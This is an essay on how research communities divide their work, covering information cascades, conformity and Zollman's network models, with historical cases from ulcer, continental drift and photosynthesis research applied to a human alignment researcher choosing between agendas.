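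In the 70% example, an overconfident researcher who reaches a cascade and follows her own impression anyway is right 70% of the time, compared with 75% if she follows the cascade. When her impression goes against the cascade, following it gives her a 43% chance of being right, compared with 57% for following the cascade. But only overconfident researchers would leave the cascade, so when she does, everyone who chooses after her can tell what her impression was.

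According to Bernardo and Welch, the best proportion of such people depends on how overconfident they are, how large the group is and how accurate private information is. In the example, a dissenter near the end of a short queue informs almost nobody, and if impressions were right 99% of the time, there would be hardly any wrong cascades to break.

A researcher who works on B while giving it only a 20% chance of being right could provide the same benefit without the false belief, as long as people know that she chooses her work by her own impression. She would still choose wrongly more often. The benefit also depends on others using what she reveals. If all 100 researchers chose by their own impressions, only about 70 would choose correctly. The 92 correct choices in the earlier example came from a group in which 21 people ignored the others and 79 didn't.

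### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested whether people follow one another like this. Each subject saw a private draw from one of two urns. The subjects then took turns guessing aloud which urn it was, in sequences of six guesses, and earned money for a correct guess. A private draw pointed to the right urn two thirds of the time.

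By Goeree and colleagues' count, a cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64% of the 45 sequences, and at least one formed and broke in 27%. Subjects whose own draw contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, though under the theory they should never do so. In a later experiment, Hung and Plott ran 89 sequences of ten guesses each, and 62% of them produced unbroken cascades.

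A sequence of six or ten guesses leaves little time for a cascade to break, so Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40. They paid subjects a dollar for a correct guess and ten cents for a wrong one, and each subject's private draw was right either five or six times in nine. The theory predicts an unbroken cascade in practically every sequence, but only 17 of the 206 sequences with 20 people and 8 of the 116 with 40 had one. Cascades formed, collapsed and formed again, usually several times within a sequence.

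The collapses were informative, because 84% of the people who broke a cascade had a draw that contradicted it. When a wrong cascade broke, the right one replaced it in more than 21% of cases, while a right cascade that broke gave way to a wrong one in fewer than 6%. Goeree and colleagues explain this partly by errors, which people make more often when they have little to lose, and partly by a tendency to give too little weight to what they knew before their own draw. Both are faults by the standards of the theory, but they helped the group learn.

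Subjects in these experiments lost little by dissenting, however. When draws were right five times in nine, a subject who broke a new cascade gave up less than ten cents on average. In one extra session, where draws were right three times in four, 28 of 30 sequences had an unbroken cascade. A researcher who goes against her field may risk years of work, so she has much more reason than these subjects to follow the others.

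### Wanting to match one's colleagues

People may also follow a crowd they think is wrong. Charles Maitland, an eighteenth-century physician, had overseen a successful smallpox inoculation in Turkey, yet he hesitated to perform one in front of his British colleagues. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, use his case to introduce a model of scientists who like to do what their neighbors do. They grant that nobody can be sure conformity caused his hesitation.

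Their main simulations have ten scientists in a random network. In each round, every scientist chooses between an option that works 50% of the time and one that works 55% of the time, tries it five times, and sees her own results and her neighbors'. To the success rate she expects from an option, she adds

k × (neighbors who chose it last time − neighbors who chose the other)

and she picks the option with the higher total. The constant k measures how much she cares about matching. With k at zero, all ten settle on the better option 96% of the time. With k at 0.0005 the figure is still 96%, but with k at 0.1 it is 55%, little better than a coin toss.

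A k of 0.1 is a strong preference for conforming. If one more of a scientist's neighbors uses the worse option than the better one, her comparison shifts by 0.2, four times the real difference between the options. The model therefore gives no reason to worry about a slight preference for conforming. But the harm from a strong preference grows with the number of options. With five options and k at 0.5, the scientists found the best one 19% of the time, about as often as if they had chosen at random, compared with more than 88% when k was zero.

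Chloe joined A because she thought it was probably better, but some scientists in this model join the worse option even though they believe the other is better. Publishing their evidence doesn't fix this, because they already share it with their neighbors. Once they all use the same option, they also stop gathering evidence about the other.

A scientist who wants to conform can keep to a minority option if enough close colleagues choose it too. When Weatherall and O'Connor arranged their scientists in two close-knit groups with a single link between them, and made k, the weight placed on conformity, large enough, the groups settled on different options in 25% to 50% of runs. They count this as a failure, since half the scientists are using the worse option. The same result could benefit a field that needed people working on both options, if the split happened to be about right.

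## Zollman's bandit model and the danger of agreeing too soon

Publishing private impressions is a good remedy for a cascade because researchers already have those impressions. But researchers often can't learn much about an agenda until somebody works on it. If a whole field drops an agenda, nobody gathers new evidence about it, so publishing can't help.

A bandit problem takes its name from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler with two machines learns something each time he plays the one that looks worse, but doing so probably costs him money. Doctors face the same choice in a clinical trial. They learn the most by giving each drug to half the patients, but once one drug looks better, they would rather not give anyone the other. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used bandit problems in 2007 and 2010 to model communities of scientists, and he designed the later model with research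 on peptic ulcers in mind.

### A learner who never finds out

Zollman describes a scientist working alone who expects method 1 to succeed 25% of the time and method 2 to succeed 75% of the time. She is right about method 2, but method 1 succeeds 80% of the time. She chooses myopically, always using the method that currently looks best and giving no weight to what she might learn from the other. So she uses method 2, which works about as often as she expected, and she may never discover that method 1 is better.

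A little mathematics shows what this costs her. Zollman represents a scientist's belief about a method by a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. They work like a count of imaginary successes and failures. Her expectation for the method is α/(α + β), and after she sees s successes in n real trials it becomes

(α + s) / (α + β + n)

Suppose her belief about method 1 has α = 1 and β = 3, which gives the expectation of 25%. If she tried the method 1,000 times and it succeeded 800 times, that one batch of trials would correct her expectation to 801/1,004, or about 80%.

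She expects that batch to lose her 500 successes, though, because she thinks it will give her 250 when method 2 would give her 750. But she also thinks there is a 1.6% chance that method 1 succeeds more than 75% of the time, in which case she could use it from then on. Averaged over all the success rates she thinks possible, being able to switch adds about one success in every 1,000 later trials. The batch therefore makes up for the expected loss if she will run more than about 512 further batches. So a scientist should test a method that she thinks is a third as successful only if she has enough of her career left to benefit from the result.

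Zollman still makes his scientists myopic. He thinks this is closer to how scientists choose their methods, partly because tenure, grants and prizes reward current success. Each member of a group also has a reason to leave the exploring to others.

### The simulation

His 2010 model puts several such scientists in a network and runs as follows:

1. Each scientist starts with a belief about each of two methods. The computer draws every α and β at random between 0 and 4.
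2. She picks the method with the higher expectation.
3. She tries it 1,000 times. One method succeeds with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.499.
4. She sees her own results and those of her neighbors in the network.
5. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, which here just means adding the successes to α and the failures to β.
6. The scientists return to step 2, and the simulation stops after 10,000 rounds. The community has succeeded if everybody has settled on the better method.

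Zollman compared three networks. In the cycle, the scientists form a ring and each sees the results of two neighbors. The wheel adds a scientist at the center who exchanges results with everyone. In the complete network, everyone sees everyone else's results. Scientists in the cycle found the better method most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network. He also ran every possible network of up to six scientists, and on average the networks with more connections did worse. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor call the cycle's advantage over the complete network the Zollman effect (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017).

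An example with ten scientists shows how sharing all results can hurt. Suppose five of them try each method in the first round. By slightly bad luck, the better method succeeds in only 49.3% of its 5,000 trials, while the worse one succeeds in 49.9%. Luck at least this bad happens about one time in six. In a complete network, all ten scientists see these results. Their initial beliefs count for at most eight imaginary trials each, so they now have nearly the same estimates as one another, and in the second round they all use the worse method. Its average stays near its true rate of 49.9%, and the estimate for the better method stays at 49.3% because nobody is testing it. There is only about a 5% chance that the worse method's average will ever drop low enough for them to switch back.

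If the ten had overestimated a method, they would have used it and discovered their mistake. Myopic scientists correct overestimates this way, but an underestimate can last indefinitely because it leads them to stop using the method that would give them the evidence to correct it.

In a cycle, each scientist sees only three of the ten results. Some of them will see the better method do well, keep using it, and produce the evidence that later convinces their neighbors. Zollman says these communities need transient diversity, in which scientists pursue different options long enough to test them fairly and then come to agree.

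### Stubborn scientists

Scientists can also keep both methods in use by being hard to persuade. In the model, a belief is harder to change when its α and β are large. Suppose two scientists both expect a method to succeed half the time, one with α and β at 4 and the other with both at 44. After 8 successes in 12 trials, the first expects a success rate of 60% and the second only 52%.

Zollman raised the upper limit on the starting α and β in networks of seven members. With a limit of 1,000, the networks ranked as before. At around 3,000 they performed almost equally, and beyond that the ranking reversed, with the complete network doing by far the best. Its members no longer gave up a method after one bad round, and they could eventually change their minds using all the available evidence.

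The cycle and the wheel got worse, however. Suppose a scientist's belief about the better method has α = 2,000 and β = 5,000, so she expects it to succeed about 29% of the time. If she has already learned that the other method succeeds 49.9% of the time, she needs to see roughly 1.5 million trials of the better one before she prefers it. In a complete network where the other six scientists all use it, this takes about 250 rounds. In a cycle where one of her two neighbors uses it, it takes about 1,500, and if neither does, she never changes her mind. Many of these sparse networks of stubborn scientists had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman counts that as a failure because some members are still using the worse method.

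Limited communication and stubbornness are therefore substitutes for each other. Stubborn people should hear everything, while those who hear little should learn quickly from it. Combining limited communication with stubbornness slows learning so much that the disagreement is no longer transient.

### Sharing data and sharing opinions

Nobody in Zollman's model defers to anyone else, so the Zollman effect is not a warning against deference. The scientists see one another's results but not one another's credences. Each forms her belief from her own starting point and the data that reach her, so she works from her independent impression, which is also her all-things-considered credence. A field can therefore agree too soon even if all its members think for themselves, provided that they see the same data and start with weak beliefs.

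For the same reason, the model can't show whether the alignment researcher should choose her work by her 60% or her 20%. Zollman's stubborn scientists most resemble a researcher who backs her own view, but they resist data. She may set aside her colleagues' opinions when she chooses her work and still drop agenda B as soon as her experiments go badly. She also needn't believe in B to work on it, whereas stubborn scientists stay with a method because they think it is better.

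Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulate agents who can share opinions as well as predictions. Each agent works with two theories of combustion at once. She has beliefs about the quantities each theory describes, such as how much gas a burning substance takes up, and a separate degree of support for each theory as a whole. She can share either kind of belief with her neighbors.

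In one experiment, eight agents observe only gas uptake, and eight observe only the change in mass. The phlogiston and oxygen theories start with the same prediction about gas uptake but opposite predictions about mass. The burned substance gains mass, as the oxygen theory predicts. When the agents share only their beliefs within each theory, the gas observers come to favor phlogiston and the mass observers favor oxygen. When they also share their support for the theories, both groups favor oxygen. In another experiment, the evidence turns against phlogiston after 80 rounds. Four agents see this clearly, and twenty see only faint signs of it. The twenty shift almost completely away from phlogiston by the end of the run, but only if the agents share their support for the theories.

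Deferring to colleagues' verdicts helps in both cases because some colleagues have evidence that others lack. The alignment researcher's colleagues know the same arguments she does, so she has less to gain from their verdicts than the twenty did. Hallgren and colleagues point out that their agents don't choose experiments and that both theories remain available throughout. Nobody in their model can stop the flow of evidence by abandoning a theory, which is the problem in Zollman's.

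### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman's two methods have success rates of 0.5 and 0.499, which are so close that if one scientist tries each method 1,000 times, the worse one comes out ahead about 47% of the time. As a rough rule, when two success rates are near 50% and differ by d, it takes about 2/d² trials of each for the difference to reach twice its standard error and so stand out clearly from chance. For Zollman's methods, this is two million trials of each.

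Rosenstock and colleagues tested how much the result depends on this choice. They mostly used Zollman's 2007 model, in which every scientist knows that one method works half the time but not whether the other is slightly better or slightly worse. They varied the success rate of the better method, the size of the community and the number of trials per round, and ran each setting at least 10,000 times. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage was under two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5% or more. That fits the rough rule that detecting a gap of 2.5 points takes only about 3,200 trials of each method, which ten scientists can run in a single round.

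Larger communities also have less to gain from limiting communication. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method 99.12% of the time and the cycle found it every time. But the cycle needed 1,977 rounds on average, about a hundred times as many as the complete network's 20.

Zollman wrote that the success rates affect the size of the effect but not the ranking of the networks. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the ranking reversed in this model, so he may be right, but over most of the range they tested they found no difference between the networks. The effect grew again when each scientist ran fewer trials per round, because small batches give misleading results more often.

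Alignment agendas presumably differ by more than a tenth of a percentage point, but alignment researchers have far fewer trials to learn from. If projects succeed 60% of the time under one agenda and 40% under another, researchers would need about 50 projects under each by the rough rule, and a project may take a year. The field could well be in the range where people give up on a good agenda too soon. This is a guess, though, and Rosenstock and colleagues admit they can't say where any real community falls in their range either.

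They also object to the obvious policy of hiding some data from scientists. The Zollman effect appears when good data are scarce, so hiding some would be an odd response. They would rather have scientists who keep testing the method that looks worse, or a rule that nobody gives up on a method before a set amount of evidence has come in, since either would let everybody see all the results. They still accept Zollman's broader claim that a community has to keep its options open for a while, which held in all the models they discuss.

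Models built differently give less clear-cut results. In one that Frey and Šešelja worked on with two colleagues, scientists exchange arguments as they explore rival theories. Making the scientists slow to switch theories didn't always have much effect on how efficiently the group inquired, but the network connecting them and the way they evaluated theories did. Diversity was associated with success only under particular conditions, so continuing to pursue rival theories was sometimes not the main reason a group did well.

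In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of this literature, Zollman himself now treats the difficulty of the problem as central. If a problem is easy, people are likely to solve it on their own, and keeping them on different options does little good.

### Leaving the exploring to others

Zollman's model assumed that scientists are myopic, meaning that they always choose the option they think better. In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) instead let scientists sometimes try the option they think worse. They ask whether scientists do best when institutions leave them alone, a condition they call the scientific state of nature.

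Their model has eight scientists. One method always yields 0. The other yields 1 on average, but with a standard deviation of 9, so even the average of 50 tries is negative about 22% of the time. In each round, a scientist uses the method with the better record so far, except that with probability ε they try the other. As before, the cycle earns more than the complete network when ε is low, but the complete network earns more when ε is high.

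Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with ε at 5% and at 35%. If all eight scientists prefer the same method, the chance that at least one of them tries the other method in a given round is 34% when ε is 5% and 97% when it is 35%. A community that keeps exploring has little need to shield its members from discouraging results, and it gains from sharing whatever its explorers find. Rosenstock and colleagues also found that both differences shrink when the better method yields more or its results vary less.

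So the group would do best if scientists explored a good deal and shared everything, but each scientist has little reason to explore. Suppose that a scientist who tries the neglected method gives up 10 units of success, and that what she learns is worth 2 units to each of the eight. The group gains 16 units in return for the 10 she gave up, but she gets only 2 of them, so everybody would like somebody else to do the exploring. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that scientists left to themselves can explore too little, and that encouraging unpopular, risky work would sometimes improve the outcome.

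The size of this problem depends on what the scientists want. An alignment researcher who doesn't mind who makes AI systems safe counts all 16 units as a gain, so she runs the test even if she is neither stubborn nor badly informed. But if she needs publications to get her next job, her position is closer to that of the scientist who gives up 10 units to gain 2.

Stubbornness is a riskier way to keep a field exploring, because some stubborn people never change their minds. Holman and Bruner modeled agents who only want to win the community over to their own view, as a company might with a drug it sells. In their simulations, better-connected communities did better, presumably because the results honest scientists get from many honest colleagues can outweigh the biased ones. A field that had cut back on communication to avoid the Zollman effect would be more exposed to such agents.

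### Which remedies are practicable

Modelers have since found many other ways to delay agreement. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compare network density with community size, the strength of prior beliefs, adaptive learning methods and weak ties. They find that reducing the number of connections is only one way to make a community more accurate, and they warn that gains in accuracy often require a lot of resources. Zollman similarly points out that whatever keeps people on different options also postpones agreement. Some of these methods are particularly likely to split a community into lasting camps.

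In 2023 the philosophers Wu and O'Connor reviewed the main proposals and asked which a real scientific community could or should adopt.

| What keeps rival methods in use | Why it works in the models | Wu and O'Connor's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Less communication | Misleading results reach fewer people | Usually does more harm than good |
| Stubbornness or mild confirmation bias | People abandon a method slowly | May help, but too risky to encourage |
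| One group ignores another's evidence | The group that ignores evidence learns slowly and tests more options | Unjust, and may divide the field; better to promote the work of the people it ignores |
| Companies keep their results secret | Everyone else has less data and explores for longer | Mainly benefits the companies; require them to share |
| Funders pay for less promising work | Some people test it whatever they believe | The most promising, though hard to get exactly right |

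They make an exception to the first assessment for teams that check the same result. The Event Horizon Telescope project had four teams produce images of a black hole from the same data, and kept them apart until each had finished. When the images turned out similar, the teams could be confident that they hadn't copied one another's mistakes. An alignment group could evaluate a model in the same way, limiting communication for a few weeks and then sharing everything.

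Secret results may matter for alignment too, since companies that build AI systems employ alignment researchers and don't have to publish everything they find. In the model behind that row of the table, the group that keeps its results secret reaches true beliefs more often, because it learns from a public field that explores for longer than it otherwise would. The rest of the field may settle on the worse method. Wu and O'Connor suggest requiring disclosure after a fixed period, so that companies still have a reason to pay for the research.

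Wu and O'Connor would prefer funders to put most of their money into the most promising work and set aside a smaller amount for the rest. This would imitate a good strategy for a single gambler, who mostly plays the machine that looks best and occasionally tries the other. Individual scientists don't have to keep switching, because a few laboratories can stay on the less promising option with long-term grants, as long as they report what they find. Wu and O'Connor add that it would be fair to compensate these scientists, since they are less likely to make a discovery and so take on extra risk for everyone else's benefit.

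Like Kitcher's division of labor, this works even if all the researchers agree on which agenda is better. It is an institutional version of a researcher deferring to colleagues about what to believe while choosing what to work on based on what the field lacks.

But a funder has to know which options are less promising, and grant reviewers may disagree about that, just as researchers do. Reviewers also tend to prefer safe and familiar proposals. Wu and O'Connor suggest weighted lotteries for such cases. The funder would reject the clearly weak applications and draw among the rest, giving the approaches it prefers a better chance without excluding the others. If the alignment researcher reports her 60%, the funder has a reason to keep agenda B in the draw even though most of her colleagues think poorly of it.

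They are cautious about how far bandit models can guide any of this. The gambler has a fixed set of machines, and he learns nothing about one machine by playing another. Suppose instead that doctors compare drugs A and B, correctly find that B is worse, and stop studying it. B might still have worked extremely well in combination with some therapy C that nobody had thought to try with it. In a field like that, it can make sense to keep people on an option even after everyone has correctly concluded that it is worse.

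## Ulcers, drifting continents and phlogiston

Zollman thought his bandit model described what had happened in research on peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or duodenum. He believed that one widely read study had persuaded the whole field to drop the better of two hypotheses. Other philosophers repeated the story, and it became the standard example of scientists sharing too much. A search of the medical literature has since given good reason to doubt the story.

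### Palmer's study

According to Zollman, physicians from the 1870s on disagreed about whether excess acid or bacteria caused ulcers. By 1900 several observers had seen spiral bacteria in the stomachs of people and other mammals, and in 1915 doctors began to relieve ulcer symptoms with antacids. Both hypotheses had supporters until 1954, when Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people and found no bacteria living there. He concluded that the earlier observers had seen contamination. Researchers then abandoned the bacterial hypothesis and worked on acid for about thirty years.

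A few doctors carried on. John Lykoudis, a physician in Greece, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success. He couldn't get his results published or convince the Greek authorities, who eventually fined him.

Two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and the trainee physician Barry Marshall, revived the bacterial hypothesis. Warren noticed spiral bacteria in a biopsy in 1979 (Thagard, *Ulcers and Bacteria I*, 1997). About thirty attempts to grow them failed, partly because the laboratory threw the plates away after two days. Over the Easter weekend of 1982 the staff left a plate in the incubator for five days, and colonies of the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* appeared. Marshall and Warren reported in *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* (1984) that they had found it in 58 of 100 patients, including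 almost everyone with an ulcer. An Australian conference had already rejected Marshall's report, though it accepted 59 of the 67 it received. In 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcers, and in 2005 Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize.

Zollman doesn't blame the researchers who believed Palmer's study, since it seemed careful and convincing. He thinks the study was too influential, and that if fewer people had read it, or more of them had been stubborn, somebody might have kept looking for bacteria.

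In Zollman's model, misleading results come from chance, and more trials correct them. Palmer, however, went wrong because he used a stain that shows the bacterium poorly. When Rollason, Stone and Rhodes examined 310 stomach specimens in 1984, they found spiral bacteria in 42.6% of them. At that rate, about 500 of Palmer's subjects would have been infected, too many for him to have missed them all by chance. A study ten times the size of Palmer's, with the same stain, would probably have been just as wrong.

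### The decade before Palmer

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, asked whether anybody was still working on the bacterial hypothesis by the time Palmer published. They searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for English-language articles from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcer. They found 184 distinct papers and were able to obtain and use 162. They searched these for words containing "bacter" or "spiroch" (spirochetes are spiral bacteria), then read each matching passage to see whether it concerned the cause of ulcers.

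Only four of the 162 papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause. Three only listed bacteria among many candidates, and one, by Barber and Franklin in 1946, discussed the hypothesis in some detail. "Acid" appeared in 145 papers. On average, "acid" appeared 14.58 times per paper and "bacter" 0.41 times.

They also searched the whole database for articles that mentioned peptic ulcers. Of the 2,579 from 1943 to 1953, ten matched "bacter", though most of the ten were about other things, such as infections after an ulcer had perforated. Of the 3,251 from 1954 to 1964, 13 matched. The share is about 0.4% in both periods, so these figures show no collapse after Palmer.

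The search has limits. Most of the papers were American. Software had indexed many of them without human checking, so the database may have misfiled some papers on bacteria. The search also wouldn't find a doctor like Lykoudis, who couldn't publish. Citation data from the period are too sparse to show how many people cited Palmer. Still, the missing papers would have to be very different from the 162 to reveal a thriving line of research.

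Why had researchers lost interest so early? Radomski and colleagues offer several possible reasons without claiming to know which mattered most:

- Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes. Edward Rosenow thought that streptococci spread to the stomach from infected teeth and tonsils, and he recommended removing the infected parts by surgery. Others couldn't reproduce his results.
- Treatments aimed at acid worked. In 1943 two surgeons introduced vagotomy, an operation that cuts the nerve controlling acid secretion, and it became the most reliable treatment for decades.
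- Many doctors blamed stress, especially when ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War.

Many researchers also thought that ulcers had several causes at once, so they were not choosing between two slot machines.

If hardly anyone was working on the bacterial hypothesis by 1954, Palmer's paper can't have ended a healthy diversity of research. At most it discouraged people from returning to the hypothesis. Zollman's simulation still shows that sharing results can end diversity too soon, but this case is no longer an example of that happening in a real science. The search begins in 1943, so it can't rule out that some earlier discouraging result had spread too widely. The failures to reproduce Rosenow's work might be such a result, but that would need separate evidence.

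A replacement for the ulcer story may be hard to find. It would have to be a case in which scientists dropped the better hypothesis because misleading results had spread, not because of dogmatism or bias. Radomski and colleagues point out that when scientists reject a good hypothesis too early, some of them usually object, which causes a controversy. A widely read mistake also has more readers who might notice it.

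### A hypothesis worth pursuing

In an earlier paper, *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, Šešelja and Straßer (2014) argue that researchers in the 1950s did not have good reason to dismiss the bacterial hypothesis. Zollman wrote that Palmer used a Gram stain, but Šešelja and Straßer identify it as hematoxylin and eosin, which shows tissue structure very well. Warren and Marshall used a silver stain, which was already routine in research on syphilis. In 1940 Freedberg and Barron had found spiral bacteria in the stomachs of ulcer patients and stressed the importance of silver staining for detecting them. Palmer cited their paper but didn't use the stain.

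Palmer's critics could therefore have answered him at the time, and the hypothesis still left questions to work on, including whether antibiotics helped. Šešelja and Straßer draw the opposite lesson to Zollman's, suggesting that information flowed too poorly among these researchers, although they say this needs further study. Hardly anybody took up Freedberg and Barron's advice about the stain, which would fit their suggestion.

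Those who continued to attribute ulcers to acid also had evidence for their view. According to a post on the blog Science-Based Medicine, treatments that neutralized or suppressed acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo. The ulcers tended to come back when treatment stopped, but doctors who could heal 90% of them had little reason to look for another cause. Ulcer research therefore neglected a promising hypothesis for decades, but it remains unclear whether too much communication was to blame.

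It is also doubtful that stubborn believers would have solved the problem. Lykoudis was deeply committed, and the field learned almost nothing from him. Warren wasn't looking for the cause of ulcers when he saw the bacteria, and Marshall joined him because the head of gastroenterology suggested it. Their work on the bacteria convinced them of the hypothesis, and only then did they have to defend it against skeptical colleagues. A rule that researchers should work from their own convictions would not have led either of them to study the bacteria.

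### Du Toit and Priestley

Kitcher mentions two scientists who better fit the picture of a lone believer, Alexander du Toit and Joseph Priestley. Alfred Wegener had proposed that the continents drift, but in the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have shown that the forces needed to move them were impossibly large. Du Toit, a South African geologist, was one of the few who kept developing the idea, and he published *Our Wandering Continents* in 1937. In the 1960s geologists accepted that continents move. Priestley, the English chemist, was among the handful who still hoped to revive the phlogiston theory in the 1790s, but it was dead by 1804.

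Kitcher thinks that Priestley and du Toit both did their fields a service. Kuhn thought it was probably unreasonable for Priestley to hold out for so long, but Kitcher replies that chemistry still benefited from having someone give phlogiston every chance to succeed. For geology he sets out a dilemma. If the evidence made it equally reasonable to accept or reject drift, then far too few geologists were working on it. If the geophysical arguments did make drift implausible, the division of work looks better, but du Toit's choice was irrational. The distinction between belief and pursuit offers a way out, because du Toit could have worked on drift without believing it, though he seems to have believed it.

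The judgment that du Toit was right to persist and Priestley was wrong relies on what people learned later. Each was in a small minority and faced arguments that most of his colleagues thought decisive. If researchers hold out in such circumstances, some will turn out to be right, like du Toit, and others wrong, like Priestley. Anyone deciding whether to adopt this policy has to count both outcomes.

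Stories about dissenters usually overrepresent those who were right. People remember du Toit because he was right, while most scientists who defended a failed theory to the end were less famous than Priestley and have been forgotten. Suppose that 1,000 scientists hold out against their fields and 20 turn out to be right. If historians write about 80% of those who were right and 2% of the others, their books will contain 16 vindicated holdouts and about 20 mistaken ones. A reader would think that holdouts are right 44% of the time, when the true figure is 2%. Among the examples in essays that praise dissent, the figure might be closer to 100%.

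The historical record is also biased in the other direction. If everyone abandons a correct hypothesis and nobody returns to it, historians can't report the loss. Ulcer research is a famous example because Warren happened to look closely at a biopsy. We can't tell how many other correct hypotheses remain abandoned, so the known cases might understate what fields lose when nobody keeps pursuing a rejected hypothesis.

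### A fair count

To find out how often researchers are right to keep working on an idea their field has dropped, a historian would have to choose cases without knowing how they ended. She might take every hypothesis that a field had largely dropped by 1950, find out who was still working on each, and follow all of them for fifty years. The method of Radomski and colleagues could help with the first step, because they selected papers by date and subject, not by whether the papers' ideas later proved correct.

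She would also need to record why people stayed, since some may have known no other technique. Only those who stayed because they believed in the hypothesis provide direct evidence on whether researchers should follow their own impressions.

Deciding who was right would be hard. Even the bacterial hypothesis doesn't explain all ulcers, since Thagard reports that anti-inflammatory drugs such as aspirin cause 35% of gastric ulcers. A hypothesis that nobody resumed might never have been judged right or wrong.

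Counting how many holdouts were right is also not enough to show whether holding out is worthwhile. A holdout who is right helps the field only if it gets the answer sooner, or develops it further, because of her. Du Toit died in 1948, well before evidence from the ocean floor persuaded most geologists, and it is hard to say how much later they would have accepted drift without him. A holdout who is wrong may do the field little harm, and she might still find something useful. A success rate of 2% could therefore be good enough if few people hold out and a success is valuable. To estimate what holding out is worth, a historian would have to compare these fields with similar ones in which everybody gave up. I don't know of anyone who has done this.

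### How photosynthesis researchers divided the work

Holdouts are only one source of diversity. In *Cooperative Division of Cognitive Labour*, Nickelsen (2021) looked for Kitcher's division of labor in the history of photosynthesis research and found researchers spread over many approaches for rather different reasons.

Between 1843 and 1918, several German chemists proposed ways plants might turn carbon dioxide into carbohydrates. Adolf von Baeyer was studying condensation reactions and put forward his model to illustrate one of them. Georg Bredig worked on catalysts and suggested that chlorophyll might be one. None of the chemists set out to solve photosynthesis by choosing a promising or neglected method. Each spent little time on the problem, and together they produced a wide range of models. Almost everyone ignored Bredig's suggestion that photosynthesis splits water, which later proved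 correct.

The chemists were testing fewer independent ideas than they had rival models. Baeyer had proposed that plants first make formaldehyde and then build carbohydrates from it. His successors kept this step in their own models, even though formaldehyde poisons cells and nobody had detected it in a plant.

By the middle of the twentieth century, photosynthesis was a field of its own, but it had only about a hundred researchers worldwide. Robin Hill had studied pigments in blood and respiration, so he studied the corresponding reactions in plants. Robert Emerson measured how efficiently algae use light. James Franck, who had won a Nobel Prize in physics, worked on the physics of the light reactions. They took up photosynthesis because some part of it suited the skills they already had. Nickelsen argues the same of Watson and Crick, who built models of DNA because neither had the expertise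 for crystallography.

The photosynthesis researchers coordinated without a central authority to assign their parts. They wrote to one another at length, met at conferences and shared data before publication, because the problem was too complicated for any of them to solve alone. Around 1960, several groups using different methods found evidence that photosynthesis involves two separate light reactions. Other researchers accepted this almost at once, and the groups shared the credit. Each group's result made the others' more convincing, unlike in Kitcher's model, where one scientist wins the prize at the others' expense.

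The photosynthesis researchers shared far more information than is best in Zollman's model, yet they didn't all end up doing the same work. A physicist who reads about a successful experiment with algae can't easily start doing such experiments himself, so differences in expertise kept the research varied despite the sharing. But Hill, Emerson and Franck were mostly working on different parts of one problem, so if one of them succeeded, the others' work became more useful. In the 1790s, by contrast, chemists' success with oxygen made work on phlogiston look pointless. The photosynthesis case is therefore a better guide for alignment agendas that complement each other than for agendas whose assumptions conflict.

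The field also had a stubborn dissenter in Otto Warburg, another Nobel laureate, who argued with Emerson for years over how much light photosynthesis requires. His colleagues came to ignore him, and later measurements supported Emerson. But opposing Warburg strengthened the ties among the other researchers, a benefit of dissent that its defenders seldom mention.

### From cases to policy

One well-documented case can refute a sweeping claim. Ulcer research shows that a field doesn't always keep a good hypothesis under active study, and photosynthesis research shows that diversity can exist without secrecy or stubbornness. A case can also suggest causes that a model leaves out, such as a bad stain or a scientist's training. But historians chose both episodes knowing that the research had eventually succeeded, so the episodes can't show which way of dividing a field's work succeeds most often.

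Du Toit's success gives the alignment researcher no reason to raise the 20% she gives agenda B. His case shows that a nearly unanimous field can be wrong, but she had presumably allowed for that, and she doesn't know how many people in his position were mistaken. If she works on B anyway, Lykoudis is the more useful example. He was right, but this did his field little good because he couldn't get other researchers to look at his results.

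## Deferring in belief while exploring in work

Du Toit seems to have both believed in continental drift and worked on it, so we can't tell from his career whether geology needed his belief or only his work. In a simulation, a modeler can separate the two by giving scientists one rule for forming beliefs and another for choosing what to test. If a group does just as well when its members defer to one another's opinions but still test unpopular options, the alignment researcher can go on giving agenda B a 20% chance without holding back her field.

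### Douven's simulation

Some people who learn that equally able colleagues disagree with them leave their credence where their own evidence put it. Philosophers call this steadfastness. In 2010 the philosopher Igor Douven compared steadfast scientists with conciliating ones in a simulation, which Douven and Kelp (2011), in *Truth Approximation, Social Epistemology, and Opinion Dynamics*, later set out in a more general form. All the scientists are trying to estimate the same unknown quantity, which lies between 0 and 1. In each round a scientist takes a measurement, which may be too high or too low, and updates as follows:

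new estimate = α × (average of nearby estimates) + (1 − α) × (latest measurement)

A conciliator counts her own estimate and any others within 0.1 of it as nearby, and her α is 0.9. A steadfast scientist counts only her own estimate, and her α is 0.5. The steadfast scientists get roughly the right answer within a few rounds but never get much closer. The conciliators take longer but end up nearer the truth. Douven and Kelp conclude that there is no general answer to how scientists should respond to disagreement, because speed matters more in some inquiries and accuracy in others.

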